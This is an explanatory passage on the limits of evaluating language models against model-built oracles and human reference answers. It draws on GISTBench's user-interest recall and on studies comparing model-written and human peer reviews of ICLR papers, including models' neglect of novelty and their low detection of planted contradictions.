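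A smaller oracle, built from seven of the open-weight models to test how stable the original was, contained 91,099 pairs of a user and a category. Of these pairs, 41.4% were verified by only one model and just 1.3% by all seven. GPT-OSS-120B verified the most, 67%, and was the only source for 17.6%. Even Qwen2-7B, the weakest of the seven, contributed 0.6% that no other model found.

The researchers suggest that the pairs with one source are mostly niche interests. If so, a larger group of models would probably have found more. The Chao1 formula, used earlier to estimate unseen categories, gives a rough minimum. Based on the 37,672 pairs verified by one model and the 19,929 verified by two, at least 35,600 pairs would be missing, or about 30,500 with a correction for having only seven models. The oracle would then contain at most about three-quarters of the pairs such models could find.

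This estimate could be too high if many of the pairs with one source are mistakes. For example, the model that screened the citations might have accepted irrelevant videos. Four people who did the same screening on 1,000 items all agreed on 77% of them, and their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.52. These figures don't show how often the model was right.

Neither the oracle nor the estimate can reveal an interest that every model misses. Suppose a user has ten interests, the models together verify six, and one model verifies three. That model's recall is 50% against the oracle but only 30% against the user's real interests. If woodworking is one of the four interests that every model missed, it never enters the oracle, and no model loses credit for missing it. Chao1 doesn't help, because it estimates what more models of the same kind would find, and those models would have any blind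 spot the current ones all share.

The oracle may also contain interests that hardly matter. It averaged at least 91 categories per synthetic user, because each of these users combines the histories of at least ten people and has about 5,000 interactions. A model therefore has about 50 batches in which to find three long watches on the same topic. Recall weights every category equally, so missing a passing interest lowers it as much as missing the user's favourite. To check whether a model misses what matters, an auditor would have to weight the categories, for instance by the time the user spent on each.

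Reference answers from people can reveal gaps that all the models share. Fostiropoulos and colleagues also tested the eight open-weight models on 593 real users who had listed their interests in a survey. The models found between 43% and 66% of the listed interests, and an interest that every model missed still counted against them. For the same users, recall against the oracle was only 10% to 34%, although the two figures aren't directly comparable. Models got credit on the survey for any matching interest, with or without evidence for it, which helps to explain why Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest survey recall but a verified precision of only 25%. Surveys also have gaps, since people may forget an interest or prefer not to admit it.

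### Model-written peer reviews

*Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgements as the reference in a different setting, the review of scientific papers. Shin and colleagues had eight models review submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and compared the results with the human reviews. The published version covers 676 papers and 3,657 strengths and weaknesses identified in their human reviews. These come mainly from the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer summarises the other reviews and justifies the decision. The main comparison includes only rejected papers, because the public versions of accepted papers include changes made after the review.

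Each strength or weakness received two labels. The target is what the comment is about, which could be the problem, prior research, method, theory, experiments, conclusion or the paper as a whole. The aspect is the quality the reviewer judged, which could be impact, novelty, clarity, validity or nothing specific. For example, a complaint that an experiment lacks a proper comparison would have "experiments" as its target and "validity" as its aspect.

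OpenAI's o3-mini assigned the labels. On 327 comments that two of the researchers had labelled together, its agreement with them was 0.81 for targets and 0.79 for aspects, on the same scale as before. But each comment could have only one target and one aspect. One comment praised both the soundness and the novelty of a paper, and the researchers counted it only under validity.

For each paper, Shin and colleagues compared the combinations of target and aspect in the model's review with those in the human reviews. They measured the match with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect match. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.373 and the worst scored 0.339. On average, the models' reviews included 40% of the combinations in the human reviews, and 30% of the combinations in the models' reviews were also in the human reviews.

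Here recall is higher than precision, the reverse of the pattern in *GISTBench*. Much of the difference arises because the models made an average of 7.9 points per paper, while the human reference contained 5.4.

The models agreed well with people on some subjects, such as weaknesses in the experiments, where the average F1 score was 0.84. For criticisms of novelty, the average was only 0.13, because the models rarely said that a paper lacked new ideas. An F1 score above zero requires at least one match, so a coverage audit with a threshold of one would still have recorded novelty as covered. All eight models had the same weakness, so an oracle built from their reviews would have contained few criticisms of novelty, and a model that omitted them would have lost little.

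Shin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human reviews, which taught it how often to raise each kind of point but not which papers to raise it for. The new version criticised novelty about as often as people did, and its overall distribution of targets and aspects was the closest to the human one, with the average Kullback–Leibler divergence falling from 0.082 for the original GPT-4o to 0.022. But its F1 score fell from 0.348 to 0.306, the lowest in the study.

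Suppose human reviewers criticise the novelty of 40 papers out of 100, and a model criticises the novelty of 40 of the same papers chosen at random. The frequencies match, but on average only 16 of the model's choices are among the 40 that people criticised. A model that criticises the experiments in almost every paper will be right more often, because human reviewers usually criticise them too. Matching a reference distribution, whether from a population or from reviewers, therefore doesn't guarantee good answers in individual cases.

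### Do newer models still overlook novelty?

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, repeated the comparison with five models from 2025 on 300 of the same papers and found that human reviewers still criticised novelty more than the models did. The models varied widely in how far their criticisms differed from people's. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the aspects each model criticised and those the human reviewers criticised, where 0 is a perfect match. The figure for GPT-4o mini comes from the reviews that Shin and colleagues released.

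| Model | Divergence from human reviewers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.441 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.491 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.171 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.090 |

GPT-5.1 was slightly further from people than GPT-4o mini, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were much closer. The gap therefore varies between models and doesn't always shrink with each generation. The divergence combines all five aspects, so it doesn't isolate novelty. Teo and colleagues also compared overall frequencies, not the points raised about each paper. The fine-tuned GPT-4o shows that a model can have a low divergence despite poor agreement on individual papers.

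The prompt may explain part of the gap. Teo and colleagues suggest that models neglect novelty because they are told to review a paper but not told how acceptance decisions help a field advance. LLM-Review, an existing review system in which GPT-4.1 is asked to write a section on "Significance and novelty", had a divergence of 0.056, the lowest of any model or system in the study. But GPT-4.1 wasn't tested with the plain prompt, so it isn't certain that the extra section caused the low divergence.

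Novelty is also hard to judge from the paper alone, because the reviewer has to know what others have already done. Shin and colleagues gave the models only the paper, while human reviewers could draw on their knowledge of the field. But access to the literature may not be enough. Teo and colleagues let their own review system search the web, and it still put more weight on validity and less on novelty than people did.

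*PeerCheck*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, compared the words used in human reviews with those in reviews by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The models' reviews focused on different terms from the human reviews and emphasized theory more.

### The right category with the wrong content

A model's review can raise the same kinds of points as a human review and still be wrong about the paper. If both criticise the validity of the experiments, they count as agreeing even if one criticism is about a missing comparison and the other is about a faulty statistical test. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the models differ from people even more in content than in categories.

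To test content directly, Teo and colleagues had a language model rewrite selected passages from 257 published papers to contradict what the papers claimed. In one paper, the claim that an image model could defend itself against attacks without outside help became the claim that it could not. This produced 1,164 altered papers with one contradiction each. The table compares how often four review systems detected the contradiction with how closely the aspects they criticised matched those criticised by human reviewers. MLR, the researchers' own system, reads a paper in three passes before writing the review.

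| System | Underlying model | Divergence from human reviewers | Contradictions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Review | GPT-4.1 | 0.056 | 6.4% |
| AgentReview | GPT-4o | 0.087 | 6.0% |
| MLR, one review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.184 | 28.3% |
| AI Reviewer | o4-mini | 0.432 | 6.5% |

The two systems closest to people in what they criticised found very few of the contradictions. MLR was further from people but found over four times as many, and combining four of its reviews raised the share found to 41%. Part of its advantage comes from the underlying model, since LLM-Review found 16.4% when it used the same version of Claude and read the full paper. The comparison involves only four systems, but it shows that agreement on categories is not a reliable sign that a review will catch errors.

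Real errors were harder to find. Teo and colleagues also ran the systems on 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake. MLR did best, but it identified exactly the stated problem in only 16% of the papers and a similar problem in 26%. When researchers assessed MLR's comments on their own manuscripts, they agreed with 92% of the strengths they rated but only 68% of the weaknesses. Authors aren't neutral judges of criticism, so some of the comments they rejected may have been correct.

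In *GISTBench*, recall likewise gives credit for a category without measuring how well the model described the interest. "Basketball" and "NBA trade rumours" would fill the same category, though only the second gives much information about the user. Fostiropoulos and colleagues therefore score the descriptions separately, by giving each one to another model, which tries to pick out the supporting videos from a set of 50. On the synthetic dataset, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest description score, 83.6%, although its recall was only 38.4%. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest recall but scored 74.0% for its descriptions.

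### How good a standard are human reviewers?

An F1 score of 0.373 is hard to interpret without knowing what a second, independent group of human reviewers would score on the same papers, because human reviewers often disagree with one another too. When Teo and colleagues compared human reviews of the same paper, the average similarity in meaning was between about 12 and 18 on a scale where identical texts score 100. They also cite an earlier study in which a GPT-4 model's feedback overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' feedback overlapped with each other.

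People's priorities may also reflect the conditions they work under. Teo and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers comment on clarity partly because they don't have time to verify technical details. If so, a model that spent less of its review on clarity and more on validity would differ from people in a useful way. The same could be true of novelty, if reviewers sometimes cite a lack of it as an easy reason to reject a paper they haven't checked closely.

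The evidence that models rarely criticise novelty is strong, but this is a blind spot only if the papers lacked novelty. The human reviews are evidence that some of them did, since a senior reviewer thought the point important enough to include in the meta-review. To confirm this, experts who had not seen those reviews would have to compare each paper with earlier work in its field.
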